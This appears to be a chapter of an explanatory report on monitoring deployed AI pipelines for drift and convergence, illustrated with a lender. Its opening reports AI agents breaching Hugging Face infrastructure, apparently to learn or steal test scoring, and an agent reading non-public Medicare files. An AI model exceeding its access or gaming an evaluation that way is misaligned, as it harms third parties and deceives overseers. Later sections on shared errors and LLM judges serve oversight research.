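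Even detailed records did not settle why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, while OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions.

The records were not enough to establish what had caused the behaviour either. METR could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it, and the agreed scope excluded the effects of training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

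OpenAI tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during these cybersecurity tasks, and found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold with the software and system prompt used in ChatGPT. This experiment provides evidence about cause that transcripts cannot provide, but the evidence comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI also changed the software and the prompt together, so the result does not show which of them matters.

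OpenAI took days to connect the attack with its own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs and matched them with its own logs, according to an account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data. Two days later, a monitoring alert led OpenAI to examine its own tests, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Each company had part of the evidence, and only by comparing it did they learn that they were probably investigating the same incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the first signs appeared well before the attack.

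### The Medicare files

A second case went unnoticed for much longer. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. The team found the run in a retrospective review of "billions" of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days after that.

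OpenAI had a record of the run in June but began searching for runs of this kind only after the Hugging Face attack, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. Services Australia also had logs, but OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email.

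The records allowed OpenAI to tell Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI also reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records. The agency checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done anything OpenAI had not described.

Searching old records on this scale is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 graphics processors to review around 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day. The company had by then informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

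The lender's records are tiny by comparison, at about a gigabyte of text a month, so it can search all of them whenever it discovers a new kind of fault. After confirming the lost digits, it should look for the same pattern in every run since C-118 went live, including applications it declined without any error. It should then add the search to its daily checks, so that finding the next case does not depend on a complaint.

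## Detecting drift after deployment

A daily search for lost digits won't catch other problems, and the lender's pipeline can get worse for reasons nobody has thought to search for, such as a new kind of applicant or a change at a supplier. To notice this drift, the lender has to compare its records over time. It also has to know what changed before it can correct the drift, because retraining a credit model on recent loans won't fix a fault in a supplier's software.

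### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example at the lender | Records that show it |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | An advertising campaign brings in more self-employed applicants | Start records, with the type of every application received |
| The right answer for a given input | A large employer closes, and borrowers whose files look the same as before default more often | True outcomes of similar files from different periods |
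| The pipeline itself | The lender edits a prompt, or a provider changes how it runs a model | Configuration versions, responding model names and reruns of old cases |
| How people use or override it | Busy loan officers accept more recommendations without reading the papers | Overrides, edits and the time an officer spends on each file |

Medical researchers use "dataset drift" for a change in the inputs and "concept drift" for a change in the right answers. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives as examples new laboratory instruments that shift test values, and new treatment guidelines that alter how a patient's data relate to the outcome. At the lender, concept drift hardly affects the extraction step, because the correct reading of a payslip that shows 2,700 stays the same. But the chance that someone with that income repays can change within weeks.

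Comparing failure rates within groups often shows whether failures rose because the mix of documents changed or because the pipeline got worse. Suppose the share of handwritten documents doubles from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes. The failure rates stay at 30% for handwritten documents and 3.3% for the rest, but total failures rise from 600 to about 867 a month. If the pipeline had become worse at reading handwriting, the 30% rate would have risen.

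Several changes can also happen together. Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) point out in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* that data from glucose monitors can shift because the sensor or its wearers change. *Validation is not enough*, a study of deployed clinical AI, tracks missing inputs, late data and unavailable fields to detect changes in how staff work. If the lender's staff stopped filling in the employer's name, the share of blank fields would jump on a particular date.

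### The population stability index

Lenders commonly monitor the mix of applicants with the population stability index (PSI). It compares each group's share in a baseline period, q, with its share now, P:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Suppose the lender groups its applicants by their main source of income.

| Source of income | Baseline share | Share now | Difference | ln(P/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
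| Employment | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Self-employment | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pension | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one group cannot cancel a fall in another.

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The 0.063 would therefore raise no alert. But the 0.1 cutoff ignores how much the index can move by chance. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that this depends on the number of applicants and the number of groups. With 100 applicants in these three groups, an unchanged population would give a PSI above about 0.06 one time in 20, so 0.063 could be chance. With 10,000 applicants,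 that threshold falls to about 0.0006, so 0.063 is far too large to be chance. With 100 applicants in ten equal groups, the index would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even if nothing had changed.

A significance test has the opposite weakness, because in large samples it can flag changes too small to matter. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although few lenders would care about so small a change. The doubling of handwritten documents gives a PSI of only 0.08, below the alert threshold, yet it adds about 267 failed runs a month. The lender should therefore calculate how many more failures or wrong decisions a shift would cause, and base its alert threshold on that number.

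The index also cannot distinguish a change in the applicants from a change in how the lender measures them. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new competitor's advertising campaign involves a credit check on everyone in the market, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

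### Drift that discarded failures hide

The lender has to calculate the PSI from all applications received. Suppose 1% of applications normally arrive in an unusual file format. A payroll company then introduces a new electronic payslip. The next month, 1,000 of the 10,000 applications include it, and the extraction program crashes on all 1,000.

| Share in unusual formats | Baseline | Next month | PSI |
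|---|---|---|---|
| All applications received | 1% | 10.9% | 0.25 |
| Completed runs only | 1% | 1% | 0 |

The mix in the log of completed runs has not changed at all. Accuracy on those runs would not change either, and the only sign of the problem would be that fewer runs were completed. If the new payslip had its own category, with a baseline share of zero, the PSI for all applications would be infinite, so a new category needs its own alert.

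Studies of drift can lose the same information. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) excluded runs with errors or refusals, so its results could not show whether the models had begun to refuse more often.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, kept every run in an experiment in which models decided whether to invest in startups with invented founders. Of 248,400 responses, 251 did not follow the required format. In one model's run, these responses were concentrated among founders with minority names or less prestigious universities, and in the later hours of the run. Dropping them would have biased that model's estimate upward, so Facchini used a fixed rule to recover a decision from each one.

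### Signals that arrive before the outcomes

A fall in accuracy would be the most direct sign of drift, but the lender learns many outcomes too late. If a bank takes on 100 customers and expects 5 to default within a year, it has to wait a year to check. By the time the lender saw a year's repayments on its March loans, it would have made another 120,000 decisions. Medicine has the same difficulty. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of a model that predicts death within six months.

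Failures, retries and overrides become known within seconds or days, so their rates often change before anyone can measure an effect on repayment. An unfamiliar document tends to crash a program, fail a check so that the model tries again, or lead an officer to correct an income. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* likewise lists frequent overrides and excessive alerts among its practical warning signs.

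These rates do not measure accuracy. A slow credit service raises the retry rate without making any decision worse, and a model that misreads incomes but returns plausible figures may raise none of the three. If officers stop reading the files, overrides can fall while errors increase. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes an extreme case, in which radiologists no longer report the X-rays that a program considers normal, so hospitals cannot compare the two readings. The paper suggests having radiologists read a random selection of those X-rays.

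A lender's monthly review of completed runs can reveal within weeks that the pipeline is misreading payslips, but it cannot show whether borrowers whose payslips were read correctly have become less likely to repay.

### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

The lender receives about 333 applications a day, of which about 20 fail. By chance, the number ranges from about 11 to 29 on most days. If the average rose to 24, a typical day would still look normal, but the failures would add up to 120 more a month. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, detects such a rise by adding up the daily excess:

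1. Choose the rise worth detecting, here from 20 failures a day to 24.
2. Take the value halfway between them, 22, as the reference.
3. Each day, add that day's failures minus 22 to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 20.

As a formula, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 22), where xₜ is the number of failures on day t.

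| Day | Failures | Failures minus 22 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 19 | −3 | 2 |
| 4 | 26 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 28 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 25 | 3 | 15 |
| 7 | 29 | 7 | 22 (alarm) |

None of these days is unusual on its own, but the total passes 20 on day 7. The total was last at zero on day 1, which suggests that the rise began around day 2, so the lender can check what went live then. If the number of applications varies from day to day, the lender should subtract 6.6% of each day's applications instead of 22.

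A lower threshold gives a faster alarm but more false ones. The figures below are approximate and assume that failures occur independently.

| Threshold | Average time to detect a rise to 24 a day | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 days | 6 weeks |
| 20 | 10 days | 1 year |
| 30 | 15 days | 7 years |

By comparison, an alarm that triggers on any day with at least 33 failures would take about 24 days to detect the same rise and would give slightly more false alarms than CUSUM with a threshold of 20.

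The best threshold depends on how much harm each extra day of delay does, how much work an alarm causes, and how many charts there are. If the lender kept 20 independent charts, one for each combination of document type and route, and each gave one false alarm a year, the lender would get a false alarm about every 18 days. Failures also come in clusters, as when a credit service outage stops 50 runs in an hour. Keeping a separate chart for each reason code prevents such an outage from looking like a general decline.

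### Rerunning fixed reference cases

An alarm shows that something changed, but not whether the applications or the pipeline changed. To find out, the lender can keep 200 old applications with verified figures and rerun them weekly in a test system, using the stored credit data. Since the inputs never change, a lasting change in the results must come from the pipeline.

The lender first has to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Suppose the unchanged pipeline gives a different result in 3% of cases, or 6 of the 200. Chance alone would produce 12 or more differences in about 2% of weekly reruns, so an alarm set at 12 would go off falsely about once a year. The alarm would almost certainly detect a provider's update that raised the rate to 11%, but it would detect a rise to 5% in only about 30% of reruns. To detect the smaller rise reliably, the lender would need more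 cases or a CUSUM of the weekly counts.

An early, widely discussed test of this kind shows how much the choice of cases matters. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because it no longer followed the prompt's instruction to work through the steps.

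*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When the critics added composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, and concluded that its ability had not declined. They also objected that the study scored code only by whether the whole output ran, so correct code failed if it had explanatory text around it.

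In the revised study, half of the 1,000 numbers are composite. GPT-4 answered "composite" 98.7% of the time in June, so its 51.1% accuracy is about what it would have scored by always giving that answer. Its 84.0% accuracy in March is well above that, but the test may have been easier than the critics' own. The critics excluded numbers with small factors, whereas the revised study includes even numbers, which are easy to recognise as composite.

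A lender would repeat the first version's mistake if all its reference cases deserved approval, because a pipeline that began to approve everyone would score 100%. The critics also acknowledged that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model's ability stays the same. For example, if the lender's next step expects only a number, an answer that includes an explanation is a failure.

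Repeating identical questions to the same model version gives a baseline for judging such changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that the same version's answers disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time on repeats.

### A changed world or a changed system

Dated configuration versions let the lender measure how much each cause contributed. Suppose the failure rate rises from 6% in March to 9% in September, and the lender changed its prompt in between. The lender runs both versions on 2,000 random applications from each month.

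| Failure rate | March applications | September applications |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| September version | 6.5% | 9.0% |

The September applications fail 2.5 points more often with either version, so most of the rise comes from the applications. The new version adds half a point, which could be chance. If the lender had looked only at the dates, it might have blamed the new prompt and restored the old one for little benefit.

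The March version may no longer be available by September. Facchini audited four hosted models in September 2025, and a year later only one was still available under the same name and by the same route. The lender can still fill in three of the four cells, because it has the original March results and the September results, and it can run the current version on the March applications.

Reference cases cannot reveal every kind of drift. They contain no examples of a document format that appeared last week, and their verified answers may go out of date, for instance if the lender changes which income it counts. The lender should add new cases regularly but keep the original set, so it can compare this week's results with those from a year ago.

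### Hosted models that change without notice

If a provider changes a model without changing its name, the lender's configuration version stays the same, and the lender can detect the change only through the reference cases. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of nine providers. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two publish a list of which release each general name currently stands for. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. The model name in each response is supplied by the provider, and none of the nine gives customers a way to verify that the model that answers is the one in the published safety tests.

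Some services that host models return the probabilities a model assigns to candidates for its next token, and changes in these values can reveal unannounced changes to the service. In the most extensive search for such changes, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months. They compared the average values from each 24 requests with those from the next 24. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that service's recent average.

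Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public files that various companies host. None were in the 19 OpenAI services. They contacted four providers, but none confirmed or explained a change; two did not reply, and two declined to share details. The strict rule for flagging changes probably missed smaller ones, and a change in these probabilities does not show that the answers got worse. But the method costs about $0.14 a year per service, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 mathematics questions, so a lender could use it to decide when to run its full set of reference cases. It works only where the provider returns the probabilities, as 23% of the reachable services on one large gateway did.

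Other studies found that a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. Facchini gave GPT-4.1 identical prompts under the same dated name in September 2025 and September 2026. The model offered more money to founders from elite universities both times, but the extra amount in 2026 was about four fifths of the 2025 amount. Chauvin and colleagues suspected no changes at OpenAI, but their monitoring ended in 2025, so the two findings are compatible. Facchini considers a change by the provider the likely explanation but could not confirm it, partly because the 2025 software did not store the name of the model that responded.

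*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model's behavior drifted under a model name that the provider documents as fixed. One component of the model's bias halved while another did not change, so a single summary score could have hidden the drift. The lender should track wrong incomes, missed debts and refusals separately, because fewer refusals could offset more misread incomes in an overall score.

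### Monitors that missed harm or signalled it falsely

Even a provider's own tests can miss a decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming tools in March and April 2026: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that repeatedly deleted its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. They affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not initially reproduce the problems. It had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop.

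The model service was unaffected in that case, but it had failed in 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, and the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. Intermittent faults are hard to find with reference cases. A fault in 1% of requests would affect about two of the lender's 200 cases per rerun, which is well within normal variation, but about 100 of 10,000 live runs.

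A risk algorithm at the US Veterans Health Administration got worse between 2016 and 2021, with pronounced changes during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* links part of the decline to a drop in how often the predicted outcomes, hospitalisation and death, occurred. For example, suppose an algorithm flags 80% of the patients who will have such an outcome and 10% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients will have it, 80 of the 170 flags are correct, or 47%. If only 50 will, 40 of the 135 flags are correct, or 30%, although the algorithm separates the two groups as well as before. The real algorithm also flagged a larger share of low-risk patients, which this calculation does not explain. The study also found shifts in the patient characteristics that the algorithm used.

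The same drift affected a measure of palliative care quality that relied on the algorithm to identify high-risk patients. A hospital's score on such a measure can change because the algorithm selects different patients, even if the care stays the same. The lender would have this problem if it judged its loan officers by how they handled files that a drifting model had marked as difficult.

Deployed models do not necessarily get worse. Vela and colleagues found that 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets degraded over time, but *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading this often-quoted figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. It recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance and retraining only after an investigation has found the cause. If the lender retrained its credit model after every alarm, it might train the model to compensate for a broken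 scanner or a provider's temporary bug.

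## Detecting convergence

Convergence occurs when different cases come to get the same outputs, or when different components or organisations come to give the same outputs or make the same errors. The drift measures can miss it because they compare a pipeline with its own past, one rate at a time. At the lender, the router may start sending nearly every file to the same model. The model that drafts an assessment and the model that checks it may misread the same handwriting. Several lenders may buy similar models and decline the same people. The lender can find the first two problems in its own records, but it can find shared declines only by comparing its decisions with those of other lenders.

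### Route entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a pipeline spreads its runs over the available routes. If route j takes a share pⱼ of all runs, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pⱼ × log₂ pⱼ

Suppose that in March the pipeline sends 50% of files to the small model, 30% to the large model and 20% to an officer. The entropy of these shares is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three equal routes. By September the shares are 90%, 8% and 2%, and the entropy is 0.54 bits. With 10,000 runs a month, chance would change the entropy by only a few hundredths of a bit.

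The applications may have changed, so the lender should run the March router on the September files. If the old router still spreads them across many models, the new router's choices have narrowed, though this may be harmless. *RouterWorld* (2026) tested routers on tasks in which an agent takes many steps. The largest model was both the most accurate and the most cost-efficient, so several routers sent everything to it, which the paper describes as rational. The collapsed router in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, however, hurt performance. On exam questions, it fell short of perfect routing by 28 percentage points for general questions and 44 for medical ones. The shortfall was much smaller on everyday instructions.

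To tell which situation it is in, the lender needs outcomes for the rerouted files. Suppose 2,200 of the September files would have gone to the large model in March and now go to the small one. The lender runs both models on a random 300 of them and has a person verify the incomes. If the small model gets 5% wrong and the large one 4%, the new routing adds about 22 errors a month, which the savings may justify. If the error rates are 20% and 6%, it adds about 308. Officers have to read a random sample of the 1,800 files that no longer reach them.

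Steady entropy does not prove that routing is sound. A router that assigned files at random in the March proportions would also have an entropy of 1.49 bits. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* warns that a router goes stale when someone adds, removes or updates a model, and a stale router may keep its old proportions.

The lender can apply the same formula to outputs, such as the reason codes for declines. If nearly every decline starts to receive the code "insufficient income", the lender should read a sample to see whether the reason fits.

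### Checks that miss the same errors

Suppose 1,000 draft assessments contain a wrong figure, and checks A and B each miss 10% of them. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or 10 drafts, but the lender's records show that both missed 50.

| Drafts with a wrong figure | B catches it | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches it | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| A misses it | 50 | 50 | 100 |
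| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The joint-failure ratio is the observed rate at which both checks fail divided by the rate expected if they failed independently, here 5% / 1% = 5. Check B misses half of the errors that check A misses, so adding it reduces the undetected errors from 100 to 50. The lender would have expected 10 based on the checks' separate miss rates.

Further checks of the same type may not help either. If the 50 drafts contain a fault that this type of check cannot detect, ten such checks would still miss it in all 50. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that a checker has the same blind spots as the model it checks if the two share a model family, prompt style or training data. It cites a test of 14 open models that missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when they were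 presented as outside text.

The lender can fill in the table only if it runs both checks on the same drafts. If the pipeline stops at the first rejection, B never runs on the 900 drafts that A caught, and nobody can calculate B's overall miss rate. The lender could run B on a random share of them anyway. The 50 drafts that both checks missed are silent failures, so the lender has to estimate their number from its random sample of completed runs.

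### Correlated errors across language models

The lender might buy its checking model from another company, hoping that the two models won't make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how different such models are by counting how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. Overall agreement would have been misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

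| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

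Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the random baseline exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Their models are also old by now, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

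*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found similar results with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting gained less than half of what independent errors would have allowed, and no combination beat the best single model. Mixing models helped a little, but changing the prompting strategy made almost no difference. A lender that asks one model the same question in three ways should therefore not count the answers as three independent opinions.

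Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. If the judge makes the same error as the model it grades, it marks the wrong answer as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity between models with a score that, like Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Nine judges graded 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

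A preference for related models is hard to distinguish from a preference for better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments by having judges from four model families compare answers from all four. Qwen answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points from their own judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the rest, a more obvious method, would have shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were better overall.

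The corrected lift was between 3.4 and 8.4 points in all four families. The judges also reversed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. A lender that uses a model to compare drafts should therefore record the order in which they appeared.

A checker from another family is usually the better choice, but it is no guarantee. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested a Qwen model on questions with misleading appeals to authority. A second model from the same family raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. A checker from a different family did better on three of the four biases tested, but the best checker depended on the bias. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) lists other ways a reviewer can lack independence, such as seeing the conversation that produced the draft.

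### Many organisations, similar models

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms. One danger is that a single fault would affect them all at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even without such a fault, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

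In one model, two employers take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each employer ranks the candidates using either its own staff or a shared algorithm, then hires the highest-ranked person still available. Staff at the two employers produce independent rankings, while the algorithm gives both employers the same ranking.

For a numerical example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to an employer. Staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, an employer can expect these points:

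| The employer uses | If the other employer uses its own staff | If the other employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 1.242 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each employer gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. Once both have switched, each gets 1.236 points, down from 1.242. When both use their own staff, the second employer to hire judges the remaining candidates independently. With a shared ranking, the second employer takes the runner-up from the same list, which may already have led the first to a poor choice. The loss in this example is only about 0.5%, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 61% of the time. The theorem shows that such a loss is possible but doesn't establish that it is large or common.

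Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look at the people whom every decision-maker fails. Their measure of homogenisation is the joint-failure ratio for any number of decision-makers:

homogenisation = share of people whom all fail / product of the separate failure rates

A value of 1 means that failures coincide as often as they would by chance. In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of models on 1,000 German credit contracts. One model predicted whether a loan was good, and the other whether it exceeded a certain amount. Pairs trained on the same contracts generally failed the same people more often than pairs trained on different ones. Failure rates were nearly identical in both cases, so accuracy figures would not have revealed the difference.

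Sharing a large base model had mixed effects. In image tests, models built on a shared base were less homogeneous than models trained from scratch, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to nine commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three for each type of task. In all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures, calculated from the published failure rates for four of the datasets, varies greatly.

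| Dataset | Failure rates of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | Ratio | Best system's failures that the others share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 | 32% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 | 59% |
| WAIMAI (sentiment) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 | 53% |

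The ratio for FLUENT is so high mainly because accurate systems should almost never fail together by chance. The last column is easier to compare. In three of these datasets, when the best system failed on a case, the other two both failed on it more than half the time.

Improving one system did little for the cases that all three systems got wrong. These cases made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected, but only 10% of its actual improvements. When Amazon's system improved on WAIMAI, it corrected 78 such cases but began to fail on 78 others that the remaining two systems also got wrong.

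These tests used standard datasets, not real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses about 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, which screens applicants through online games. Its models screened applications for 156 employers and did not recommend 41.8% of them on average. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the four outcomes had been independent, each with a 41.8% chance of no recommendation, the figure would have been about 3%. The paper's own comparison, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also found more people rejected everywhere than independent outcomes would produce, for every number of applications.

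In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and rejections coincided about as often as expected by chance. The contrast suggests the common vendor matters, but the jobs and stages of hiring also differed between the studies. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect several applications even if the models were very different. The data do not show which rejections were mistakes.

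### Hard cases and better models

Some cases are hard for every check, which could explain many joint failures. Suppose 200 of the lender's 1,000 wrong drafts come from barely legible payslips, and each check misses half of these 200 and none of the other 800. If the checks err independently on the 200, both miss a quarter of them, or 50. This produces the table above, with its ratio of 5, even though the checks share no blind spot.

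The lender is equally exposed either way, but the remedy differs. It should send illegible payslips to an officer, whereas a shared blind spot calls for a different type of check. To tell which problem it has, the lender can ask an officer to rate each payslip's legibility without seeing the results, then calculate the ratio within each legibility group. For the 200 hard drafts in the example, the ratio is 25% / (50% × 50%) = 1. A ratio well above 1 within a group would suggest a shared blind spot, or a kind of difficulty that the officer did not rate. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that one model's errors as a checker clustered strongly, but could not separate the two explanations.

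Toups and colleagues used images of faces that ten people had labelled to test how far difficulty explains joint failures. All three systems failed more often on images that divided the labellers, but they also failed on some that nearly everyone had labelled the same way. Difficulty alone would explain the joint failures only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

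Human experts also make the same mistakes as one another. In a set of skin images, two dermatologists failed on the same images more often, relative to chance, than two models did. But the models' joint failures were 8.2 points above the chance rate on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it on the lightest, while the dermatologists showed no significant difference between the two skin tones.

A shared model may still be worth having if it is more accurate. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers, independently of one another. Only one good borrower in 100,000 would be refused by all five. If the lenders all adopt one model that wrongly refuses 4%, each lender refuses fewer good borrowers, but 4,000 in 100,000 are refused by all five. The better choice depends on how much worse it is to be refused by every lender than by one.

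In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the danger of exclusion is overstated. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however many algorithms employers use. Discrimination may also be easier to detect in a single algorithm. The point about fixed numbers applies less well to credit, where lenders can approve more or fewer people, although having several independent lenders also gives a bad borrower more chances to get a loan.

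Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that several algorithms of similar quality contain more information than one. Firms could combine the algorithms into an ensemble, but it is unclear whether this is practical, and the voting results above suggest the gain may be small.

In simulations by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly assigned language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. But when each employer could hire only one person, successful applicants got jobs they liked better if all employers used the same model. Employers did best with the newest models, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more alike. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall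 welfare in its model of a hiring market. These results concern totals and averages, so they don't determine what anyone owes applicants whom every system rejects.

### Outputs that return as data

Convergence can reinforce itself if a pipeline's outputs become its inputs. Suppose the lender trains its next extraction model on past runs and treats the incomes in them as correct. The new model learns to read certain 7s as 1s. If the test cases come from the same runs, the model scores 100% by repeating the error.

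Models trained repeatedly on generated data can also lose rare cases, an effect called model collapse. For example, suppose 1% of payslips have an unusual layout and a developer generates 100 artificial payslips to train the next model. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none has that layout. In that case, a model trained only on those 100 has no example of the layout to reproduce in later training data.

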